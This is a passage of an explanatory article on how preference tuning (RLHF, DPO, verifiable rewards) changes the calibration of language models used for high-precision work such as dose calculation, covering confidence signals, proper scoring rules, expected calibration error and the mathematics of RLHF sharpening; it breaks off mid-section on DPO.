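# How preference tuning changes the calibration of models used for high-precision work

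## What preference tuning is and what it means to be calibrated

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using judgements of which of two answers is better. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Any effect of preference tuning on calibration matters when someone has to decide whether to act on a model's answer without checking it.

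Suppose a nurse asks a model how much paracetamol suspension to give an 18-kilogram child at 15 milligrams per kilogram, from a bottle with 120 milligrams in every 5 millilitres. The model answers 11.25 millilitres, with a stated confidence of 99%. The answer is correct, but the nurse could confirm that only by redoing the calculation, which is the work the nurse wanted to hand over. To judge the 99%, the nurse needs to know how often the model is right across all the dose calculations to which it attaches that confidence. If 99 in 100 are right, the nurse can take the figure at face value. If 95 in 100 are right, errors are five times as common as the figure implies, and the nurse cannot tell this from the reply.

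### The stages of training

That figure comes from a model trained in several rounds, each with a different target. The first and largest round is pretraining. A neural network processes a huge body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the network to reduce its prediction error. To generate text, the model adds a token and then predicts again from the longer text (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The model that pretraining produces is called a base model.

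A base model's probabilities concern text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should have some knowledge of the misconception but should not assert it as true in half of its replies. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, argue more broadly that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The method they developed at OpenAI to address this was standard for some years, and most later methods build on it.

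Preference tuning begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, to reproduce those answers. The training set contained about 13,000 prompts. At this stage the model is still learning to predict tokens, but the text now consists of good answers. Many developers now use other models, rather than people, to write most of the answers.

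Preference tuning follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), partly because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer the labellers would prefer. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model toward higher-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the language model close to its SFT version, because the reward model's scores are accurate only on text similar to its training data. Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons.

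Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on stored pairs of answers, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference. The language model writes no new answers during this training. With either method, the judge may be a person or another model, and the label records only which answer won. An answer can win because it is correct, but also because it is clear, polite or sounds sure.

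Verifiable-reward training replaces the judge's preferences with a program that checks the answer. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for this stage, in which the model receives a reward only if the check succeeds. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as sampling some responses, assigning each a number, and adjusting the model so that responses with higher numbers become more likely. In the strictest form, the number is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. On the nurse's problem, an answer of 11.25 would get 1 and an answer of 11.5 would get 0, however well either reply was written.

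Most models in use have gone through several of these stages, together called post-training. Tülu 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then verifiable-reward training. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues used the same order for the reasoning version of the Allen Institute for AI's model family, and also trained a variant that goes straight from the base model to verifiable rewards. The order varies, though. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the sequence for Apertus 1.5, another open model, as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Mellum 2 went from SFT to verifiable rewards without RLHF, because a program could check every prompt in the training set and a reward model would only have added noise.

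A "before and after tuning" comparison of a base model with the released product usually covers two or three kinds of training, and a change in calibration could come from any of them. It could also come from the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces the conversational version of Olmo 3, whose SFT stage starts from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and then uses about 2.2 million different examples with the reasoning removed. Two checkpoints with the same stage name can therefore have been trained on quite different data.

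With open models, researchers can test the checkpoint from each stage. Commercial developers disclose much less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) mentions instruction-tuning data, reinforcement-learning data and human-preference data without stating their order. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training in one sentence, and a note on crowd workers lists "preference selection" among their tasks. Neither company publishes the intermediate checkpoints.

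### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers infer a model's confidence because it has no single value they can look up. They do this in four main ways, each of which is a group of related methods. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation, covers 27 methods.

Token probabilities give the most direct measure of confidence. Suppose a model gives a dose in mL as 11.25, written as three tokens, "11", "." and "25", with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80. Their product, 0.684, is the probability of the whole string. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, instead take the geometric mean, here about 0.88, so that a long answer does not score low just because it is long. Both figures describe one wording of the answer and are not strictly the probability that the dose is right. A model that splits its probability between "11.25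 mL" and "11¼ mL" will therefore look unsure, even though both are the same dose. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, raise the same problem with "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They find multiple-choice questions with lettered options easier to interpret because each answer is a single token. Token scores also depend on the preceding text. Kim and Kang stress that the same answer gets a different score after a bare question than after a prompt that also requests a confidence figure.

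Kadavath and colleagues also proposed P(True). The researcher gives the question and the proposed answer back to the model, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and reads the probability of "(A)". This avoids the wording problem, since every phrasing of a right answer should be judged true. But the model is judging its own answer, and it has no explicit way to distinguish text it wrote from text someone else supplied. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the token's probability, whereas *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* asks the true-or-false question several times and uses the share of "true" replies.

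Stated confidence, which is what the nurse saw, is a percentage or a phrase such as "probably" or "I'm not certain" that the model writes. Kim and Kang request the answer and the percentage in one reply, while *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* shows the model its finished response and then asks for a number from 0 to 100. Phrases need an extra step to convert them into numbers, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats them as a separate signal from percentages. The model generates the "99" in "99% sure" in the same way as any other token, and nothing in that process forces the number to match the probabilities the model assigned to the digits of the dose.

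The remaining method is to ask the model the same question twenty times, with random token selection left on, and count how often each answer comes up. If 14 of the replies give 11.25 millilitres, the confidence in that answer is 70%. This needs no access to the model's probabilities, but twenty answers take about twenty times as much computation as one, and the user has to decide which replies count as the same, which is simple for numbers but much harder for paragraphs. The method also can't detect consistent errors, because a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%.

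The readings for the nurse's one answer might be 0.88 from the tokens, 0.80 from P(True), 99% as stated and 70% from repetition. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that token probabilities, stated confidence and cues such as hedging are "not interchangeable", because a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on another. They want evaluators to name the signal they test in every evaluation. Someone at a chat window sees only the generated text, as does software that acts on the model's replies, so the nurse may learn little about the 99% on the screen from a finding about token probabilities.

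### Calibration and accuracy

Formally, a model is calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*, a fraction *p* of the answers it gives at that level are correct. The definition applies to a collection of answers, so a single answer given with 99% confidence, whether right or wrong, is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, regardless of the confidence attached to them. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to check because it is the same for all of them. A second model might also be right 60% of the time, but give half its answers 95% confidence and the other half 25%, and be right at exactly those rates. It is no more accurate and also perfectly calibrated, but its user can rely on the first half and discard or recheck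 the second. A third model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 99% confidence is more accurate than the other two but miscalibrated. Forecasters score calibration separately from the ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because a change to a model can improve one and worsen the other.

Calibration also depends on which questions are included. For example, a dosing model might report 90% confidence in every answer, handle five adult prescriptions for every child's, and be right on 96% of the adult doses and 60% of the children's. It would then be right on 90% of all doses, so it would count as calibrated overall. But a nurse checking a child's dose needs the accuracy for similar doses, and the model would be wrong on 40% of children's doses, four times the rate its stated confidence implies.

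A percentage also doesn't show where the doubt comes from. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish doubt caused by an ambiguous question from doubt caused by the model's lack of knowledge. If a chart gives a weight without units, for instance, the question is ambiguous, and the model should hold back until someone clarifies it. If the model lacks knowledge, a reference book might settle the question.

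### High-precision work

High-precision work consists of tasks that have an exact right answer and serious consequences for a wrong one, such as calculating doses, keeping a company's accounts or setting the tolerances on a machined part. In other work, such as summarizing, many of a model's errors are tolerable because a nearly right answer is still useful. But a dose with the decimal point one place out is ten times too large or too small, and it reads as fluently as the correct one.

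Work of this kind normally gets some check, such as from a second pharmacist or an auditor. Checking takes time, so people tend to check the answers that look doubtful. Suppose a model calculates 1,000 doses and gets 950 right, and a pharmacist rechecks every dose with a confidence below 95%. If 45 of the 50 wrong doses fall below that line, and the pharmacist catches them all, five reach patients. If the model instead gives every dose 99% confidence, the pharmacist rechecks none of them and all 50 wrong doses reach patients. The accuracy is 95% either way. Wrong answers with high confidence do the harm because nobody rechecks them, while those with low confidence take some of the pharmacist's time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, whose examples include drug dosages and invented legal citations, see the danger less in the mistake than in the lack of any warning.

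A model that hedges on every answer saves no work, because the pharmacist still has to check all 1,000 doses. When a model's output goes straight into other software, the only check may be a rule that accepts answers above some confidence level. An overconfident error can pass this check and affect every later step.

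## How a probability is scored

Calibration is a property of many answers together, so evaluators score each answer from its confidence and its outcome, then average the scores. They must choose the formula carefully, because a poor one gives the best average to a forecaster who reports a probability they don't believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that weather forecasters often found it easier to analyse the scoring system than the weather, and so might forecast something they did not expect.

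### Scores that reward an honest report

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The linear score, which is the probability the model gave to whatever turned out to be true, is not proper. Suppose each of a model's answers to a set of dose questions has an 80% chance of being right. If the model reports 80% every time, it scores 0.8 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one, and would average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it reports 100% every time, it would average 0.80, so anyone choosing between models by this score would pick the overconfident one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) reject the linear score "despite its intuitive appeal" in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

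The Brier score is strictly proper. For one answer it is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Let *q* be the true chance that the answer is right and *r* the confidence that the model reports. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *r*² − 2*qr* + *q*

= (*r* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

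The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the same whatever the model reports, and (*r* − *q*)² is zero only when *r* equals *q*. If the true chance is 80%, an honest report of 80% has an expected score of 0.16, a report of 99% has 0.196, and a report of 100% has 0.20.

Brier's own version added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as in the form above. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

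The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, a right answer at 99% scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 4.6. A wrong answer scores 9.2 at 99.99% and infinity at 100%. The Brier score for those three errors only rises from 0.98 to 1, so the choice between the two rules matters most where confident errors do serious harm. Gneiting and Raftery also give a proper score for numeric ranges. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used five proper scores as training rewards in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*.

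### A thousand answers

For example, a model might give 1,000 answers and report only two levels of confidence. This is fairly realistic. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its reports.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
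| 99% | 828 | 72 | 900 | 92% |
| 60% | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 878 | 122 | 1,000 | 87.8% |

The squared errors add up to 828 × 0.01² + 72 × 0.99² + 50 × 0.40² + 50 × 0.60² = 96.65, which gives a Brier score of 0.0967. The 72 confident errors account for 73% of that total. Expected calibration error (ECE), the most common measure in work on language models, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Here it is 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.073.

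A Brier score of 0.0967 does not show what is wrong with the model. The meteorologist Allan Murphy made it more informative in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) by splitting it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so a high value is bad despite the name. Here it is 0.9 × (0.99 − 0.92)² + 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.50)² = 0.0054. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy, or 0.9 × (0.92 − 0.878)² + 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.878)² = 0.0159. It is high when accuracy differs greatly between confidence levels, and 90% of it in this example comes from the 100 doubtful answers. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and here it is 0.878 × 0.122 = 0.1071. To five decimal places, reliability minus resolution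 plus uncertainty is 0.00541 − 0.01588 + 0.10712 = 0.09665.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler derivation that needs only three Brier scores. The model's actual reports score 0.0967. Replacing each report with the accuracy at its confidence level, so that 99% becomes 92% and 60% becomes 50%, gives a score of 0.0912. Replacing every report with the overall accuracy of 87.8% gives 0.1071. Reliability is the first score minus the second, which is how much recalibration lowers the score. Resolution is the third minus the second, which is how much better the recalibrated reports score than the overall average alone. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score splits in a similar way, and that a better-informed forecast has higher resolution.

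### Reliability diagrams and AUROC

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The example's two points, (0.99, 0.92) and (0.60, 0.50), are both below the diagonal. Reliability is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and resolution is the average squared vertical distance to a horizontal line at 0.878, with each point weighted by its number of answers. The plot should show these counts, because the two points look equally important even though the first represents nine times as many answers as the second.

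Brier published an early table of this kind for 85 rain forecasts. It rained after no more than half of the forecasts that put the chance of rain at 80% or higher, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. He added that forecasts can match observed frequencies well and still not be useful, because the most useful forecasts are near 0 or 100%.

*A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) relates all these measures to the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, meaning how often each forecast occurs with each outcome. For the 1,000 answers, this distribution is the four counts of right and wrong answers in the table. *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (Brown, 2002) describes the two ways to split it. An evaluator can group the answers by confidence and check how often each group is right, which leads to reliability, resolution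 and ECE, or group them by outcome and check what confidence the right and wrong answers had. In the example, 94% of the right answers had 99% confidence, but so did 59% of the wrong ones.

AUROC is calculated from the grouping by outcome. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The 878 right answers and 122 wrong ones form 878 × 122 = 107,116 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 41,400 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 3,600, and the other 62,116 are ties. AUROC is therefore (41,400 + 31,058) / 107,116, or about 0.68, while random guessing would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a model could raise every confidence by the same amount without changing its AUROC, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out.

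Real forecasts can do well on one grouping and badly on the other. Brown gives figures for two sets of forecasts of icing on aircraft in flight. The longer-range forecasts gave icing an average probability of 52%, which matched how often it occurred. But they averaged 59% when icing occurred and 45% when it did not, a modest difference. The short-range forecasts were too high overall, averaging 46% although icing occurred 35% of the time, but they separated the cases better, averaging 66% when icing occurred and 37% when it did not. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that official rain forecasts in the United States were also relatively well calibrated but somewhat lacking in resolution and discrimination.

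### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration in the example means reading 99% as 92% and 60% as 50%. This reduces the reliability term to zero, which lowers the Brier score from 0.0967 to 0.0912. Resolution stays at 0.0159 and AUROC at 0.68 because the answers remain in the same two groups, in the same order.

Suppose that further training leaves the answers unchanged but raises the probability on the 100 doubtful ones to 99% as well. Accuracy is still 87.8%, but reliability worsens to 0.0125, resolution falls to zero, AUROC falls to 0.5 and the Brier score rises to 0.1197. Recalibration can turn every 99% into 87.8%, which makes the model perfectly calibrated and lowers the Brier score to 0.1071. It can't lower the score further, because the doubtful answers now have the same probability as all the others and no rule based only on that probability can pick them out. Before the change,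 a pharmacist with time to check 100 answers would have caught 50 errors by checking the ones marked 60%, but afterwards 100 checks would catch about 12.

The same limit applies to any order-preserving recalibration, meaning one that never gives a lower value to an answer that started with a higher one. It can correct the size of the numbers and merge groups, but it cannot separate answers that had equal confidence or correct a wrong order. Restoring lost resolution takes new information. For example, if the model was less accurate on children's doses than on adult doses, a recalibration that also used the patient's age could separate the two. Another measure of the model's confidence, such as agreement among repeated answers, might also separate them.

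Even the gain in reliability is an estimate. The accuracy of the 60% group is based on 100 answers and has a standard error of five percentage points, so it is only two standard errors from 60%. The gap in the 99% group is much clearer, at nearly eight standard errors. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* warns that decomposing a sample's score overstates how much recalibration can improve it, because the corrections are fitted and judged on the same data. Fitting the corrections on one set of answers and scoring them on another avoids this problem.

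### The faults of expected calibration error

When a model reports many different confidence values, the evaluator has to sort them into bins, and the choice of bins affects ECE. Suppose half of a model's answers have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have 60% confidence and are right 70% of the time. If the two halves go in separate bins, each is off by ten points and ECE is 0.10. If they share one bin from 50% to 100%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 75%, so ECE is zero.

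Changing the number of bins can change the ECE of the same set of answers. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) scored a classifier that estimates confidence from a model's internal activations. On the same 842 answers, its ECE was 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of an image classifier and found that the relation between ECE and predictive quality reversed when they reduced the number of bins from 2,000 to 5. A comparison of two models by ECE is therefore weak evidence if the difference is small and the evaluators tried only one set of bins.

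The problem is worse for stated confidence because models use so few values. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 for 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. Most equal-width bins are nearly empty as a result. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead puts an equal number of answers in each bin, although reports like Gemini's would force it to split identical values between bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses as many bins as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) adds a smoothed version of ECE that has no sharp boundaries. These methods are less arbitrary, but they can give different figures, so results that use different methods are hard to compare.

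Binning also distorts Murphy's three terms slightly. Siegert explains that the terms describe forecasts rounded to their bin averages, so they may not add up to the Brier score of the original forecasts.

ECE is also too high on average in small samples. By chance, a bin's accuracy will be a little above or below its confidence, and because ECE takes absolute values, these deviations cannot cancel between bins. If a perfectly calibrated model has 25 answers in a bin at 90% confidence, its accuracy in that bin will typically be off by about five percentage points, so ten such bins would give an ECE of about 0.05. Using more bins leaves fewer answers in each and makes the error larger. Two models tested on different numbers of questions can therefore differ in ECE even if they are equally well calibrated.

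A more serious fault for high-precision work is that a model can have an ECE of zero while giving every answer the same confidence, which doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. If the model in the example gave all 1,000 answers a confidence of 87.8%, its overall accuracy, its ECE would fall from 0.073 to zero. Its Brier score would worsen from 0.0967 to 0.1071, because the original confidences were informative despite being too high. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence can also give a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 99.5% of the time and always reports 100% has an ECE of only 0.005.

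Ghosh and colleagues found the same reversal in language models. They tested five small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on factual questions and mathematics, and compared stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers. The comparison below uses ten bins and covers the 842 questions for which they had every signal. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
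|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has half the ECE of the other signal, but also half the resolution and a worse Brier score. It stayed close to the models' average accuracy, which kept the calibration error low without separating right answers from wrong ones. The models are small and their accuracy is far too low for dosing, so little can be inferred from the figures about current products. They do show that ECE can favour the less useful of two signals from the same models.

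ECE can also hide rare confident errors. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 990 answers and gives the other ten 99.9% confidence, but gets five of them wrong. If those ten are binned separately, they add only 0.005 to ECE. If they share a bin with answers on which the model is slightly underconfident, they may add nothing. The five errors also add only about 0.005 to the Brier score, but they add 0.035 to the logarithmic score, which is easier to notice. For dosing or accounts, an evaluator would do better to count the errors above a high confidence level than to rely on any average.

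### Calibration measures that reward truthful reports

ECE is not a proper score because it can favour a constant report over a truthful one. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) formally defines a calibration measure as truthful if a forecaster minimizes the expected error by reporting the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that ECE and all other calibration measures known until then fail this requirement. Whatever the outcomes, replacing every report with the average of those reports never increases a forecaster's error and often reduces it.

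Their alternative, the averaged two-bin calibration error, divides the answers into two bins by whether their confidence falls below or above a boundary. For each boundary, the evaluator adds up confidence minus outcome within each bin, squares the two totals, adds the squares and divides by the square of the number of answers. The measure is the average of this result over all boundaries between 0 and 1. Its expected value is the sum of a term for the squared error of the stated confidences against the true probabilities and a term for chance variation in the outcomes. As with the Brier score, the stated confidences do not affect the chance term, so a forecaster gains nothing by misreporting.

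Scoring a language model's confidence needs one more correction, because the model produces the answer as well as the confidence and can therefore change which event the evaluator scores. Lu and colleagues show that this makes the calibration measure untruthful, and that adding the error rate divided by the number of answers restores truthfulness. For 1,000 answers with 122 errors, the added term is about 0.00012. In their image-classification tests, the truthful measures gave the same qualitative ranking with five bins as with 2,000.

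No useful calibration measure can be exactly truthful when the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example with a run of fair coin flips, then a run of certain failures and a run of certain successes. An honest forecaster says 50%, then 0%, then 100%, and usually has a nonzero ECE because the coin flips rarely come out exactly even. A strategic forecaster also says 50% on just enough of the certain cases to make the outcomes of its 50% forecasts split evenly, which gives it an ECE of zero. Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can completely rule out such gains and still distinguish calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts over a long run, though they construct measures that come extremely close. This limit does not affect an ordinary benchmark, where the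 model gets no results until the test is over.

Even a truthful calibration measure captures only calibration, so it can give almost no credit for resolution. In the 1,000-answer example, the averaged two-bin error is about 0.0048 for the original overconfident reports and zero for a constant report of 87.8%. If the true probabilities were the recalibrated 92% and 50%, honest reports would beat the constant by an average of only 0.000016 by this measure over fresh samples of 1,000 questions. The Brier score would separate them by 0.0159, the full value of the resolution.

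## What each training objective does to a model's probabilities

A training objective is the quantity that training optimizes, and it determines the probabilities the model learns. Pretraining optimizes a proper scoring rule for the next token. RLHF instead maximizes a reward, and DPO applies a proper scoring rule to raters' choices, which can differ from the right answers.

### Next-token training

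The loss at each position in the training text is the logarithmic score for the token that actually came next, and the losses over a passage add up to the score for the whole passage. Averaged over the training data,

expected loss = entropy of the data + KL(data ‖ model),

an identity from which Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, begin their analysis of calibration. The entropy does not depend on the model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.

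No real model reaches that minimum, but calibration requires much less. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that is right 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident. Lowering its confidence to 60% on those questions would reduce the expected loss from 0.696 to 0.673, so an easy improvement remains. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type, based only on its confidence in its top answer, can lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds such improvements whenever the network can learn them easily. That is plausible because developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point, which may explain why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

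The proof applies to confidence in meanings as well as in tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues measure confidence in a meaning by sampling repeated answers and grouping them by meaning. To lower its confidence in a dose of 11.25 millilitres, a model has to make every wording of that dose less likely, starting from the first token. This requires predicting, before it writes anything, how likely it is to arrive at that dose. The theory therefore predicts calibration when a base model answers directly, but not when it works towards an answer in steps.

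Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on two sets of trivia questions and two of mathematics problems, with 50 samples per question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but they were underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on the mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted. In a further test of Qwen2.5 models, calibration was better where a small add-on to the network could predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. A dose calculation with written working resembles the mathematics problems answered with written reasoning, for which the theory does not predict good calibration.

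The training data also limits calibration. A base model's probabilities are about which text is likely to appear, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on questions about common misconceptions. Their theory predicts calibration on a small part of the text, such as questions about children's doses, only if pretraining has left no easy improvements on those questions.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on a calibrated base model's errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A system that looked answers up in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would no longer match the distribution of the text. The bound uses a weak form of calibration,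 checked at a single probability threshold, so it does not imply that correcting a base model's errors always raises its ECE.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, so the same theory applies, but the model's calibration on other questions depends on how well the example answers represent those questions.

### The optimum of RLHF

RLHF replaces the scoring rule with a reward and a penalty. For one prompt, let π₀(*y*) be the SFT model's probability of answer *y*, and *r*(*y*) the reward model's score for it. Training looks for new probabilities π that maximize

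Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. To find the best π, define

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for *r*(*y*) and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is fixed, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. So at the optimum each new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β). Rafailov and colleagues used this result to derive DPO.

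With two answers, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the first answer's reward minus the second's. Suppose the SFT model gives the first answer a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3, and the reward gap is 1.

| β | Odds multiplied by | First answer, if it has the higher reward | Second answer, if it has the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
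| 1 | 2.7 | 0.864 | 0.538 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.945 | 0.760 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.99998 | 0.9999 |

If the SFT model was calibrated, the first answer is right on 70% of questions like this one. If the reward favours the first answer on all of them, whether or not it is right, a model tuned with a β of 0.5 gives that answer a probability of 0.945, although it is still right only 70% of the time. The expected logarithmic loss rises from 0.61 to 0.91, or to 3.25 with a β of 0.1. Pretraining would push these probabilities back down, but RLHF has no term that penalises them for being inaccurate.

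A reward gap of 1 is not extreme. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, which most reward models use, the chance that a rater prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)), or 73% for a gap of 1.

A model that gains evidence for an answer should become more confident in it, so sharpening is not always a mistake. The RLHF optimum has the same form as Bayes's rule, with exp(reward gap/β) as the strength of the evidence. Suppose the only new evidence is a single check that picks the right one of two answers 73% of the time. If it picks the first answer, the model should multiply that answer's odds by 0.73/0.27, or 2.7, which raises its probability from 0.70 to 0.86. RLHF makes the same update when β and the reward gap are both 1. With a β of 0.1, the same gap counts as much as ten independent checks that all agree. RLHF would preserve calibration if the reward gap divided by β matched the real evidence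 about which answer is right. But developers use β to keep the model near text that the reward model can judge, and its value need not reflect how often raters are right.

### When recalibration can undo the sharpening

Some rewards have exactly the same effect as lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a model concentrates on its most likely answers. A temperature of *T* raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reward is *a* times the logarithm of the SFT model's probability, the RLHF optimum is proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 + *a*/β.

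In the example, a gap of 1 between answers at 0.7 and 0.3 implies an *a* of 1.18, so with a β of 0.5 the power is 3.36. This increases a probability of 0.70 to 0.945 on this question, and one of 0.90 to 0.9994 on another question with two possible answers. A temperature of 3.36 reverses both changes exactly. A single temperature, fitted on questions with known answers, therefore corrects the model's probabilities on all questions, and the tuning has not reduced resolution.

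Recalibration fails when the reward depends on something unrelated to correctness, such as how assured a reply sounds. Suppose the SFT model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.6 on the other half, and is right at those rates. The reward is neutral on the first half. On the second half, the top answer reads better and gets a reward 0.9 higher than its rival's. With a β of 0.5, its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Recalibration can't separate the two groups because all the top answers now have the same confidence, although one group is still right only 60% of the time. With a slightly larger reward gap, the less reliable answers would have higher confidence than the more reliable ones.

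The SFT checkpoint's probabilities still contain the lost distinction, so anyone with that checkpoint can recover it. In principle, someone with the tuned model and the exact rewards could also recover it by dividing exp(*r*/β) out of the tuned model's probabilities. Customers of commercial models usually have neither the SFT checkpoint nor the rewards.

### DPO and the claim of infinite margins

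DPO has the same optimum as RLHF when the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' preferences, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show. For a stored pair with a winning answer *w* and a losing answer *l*, define the margin as

*m* = β [log(π(*w*)/π(*l*)) − log(π₀(*w*)/π₀(*l*))].

The quantity *m* is β times the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the winner *w* against the loser. The DPO loss for the pair is log(1 + exp(−*m*)), which is the logarithmic score for a forecast that the rater will choose *w* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m*)). Xie and colleagues stress that DPO therefore fits the probability that one answer beats another, not the probability that an answer is right.

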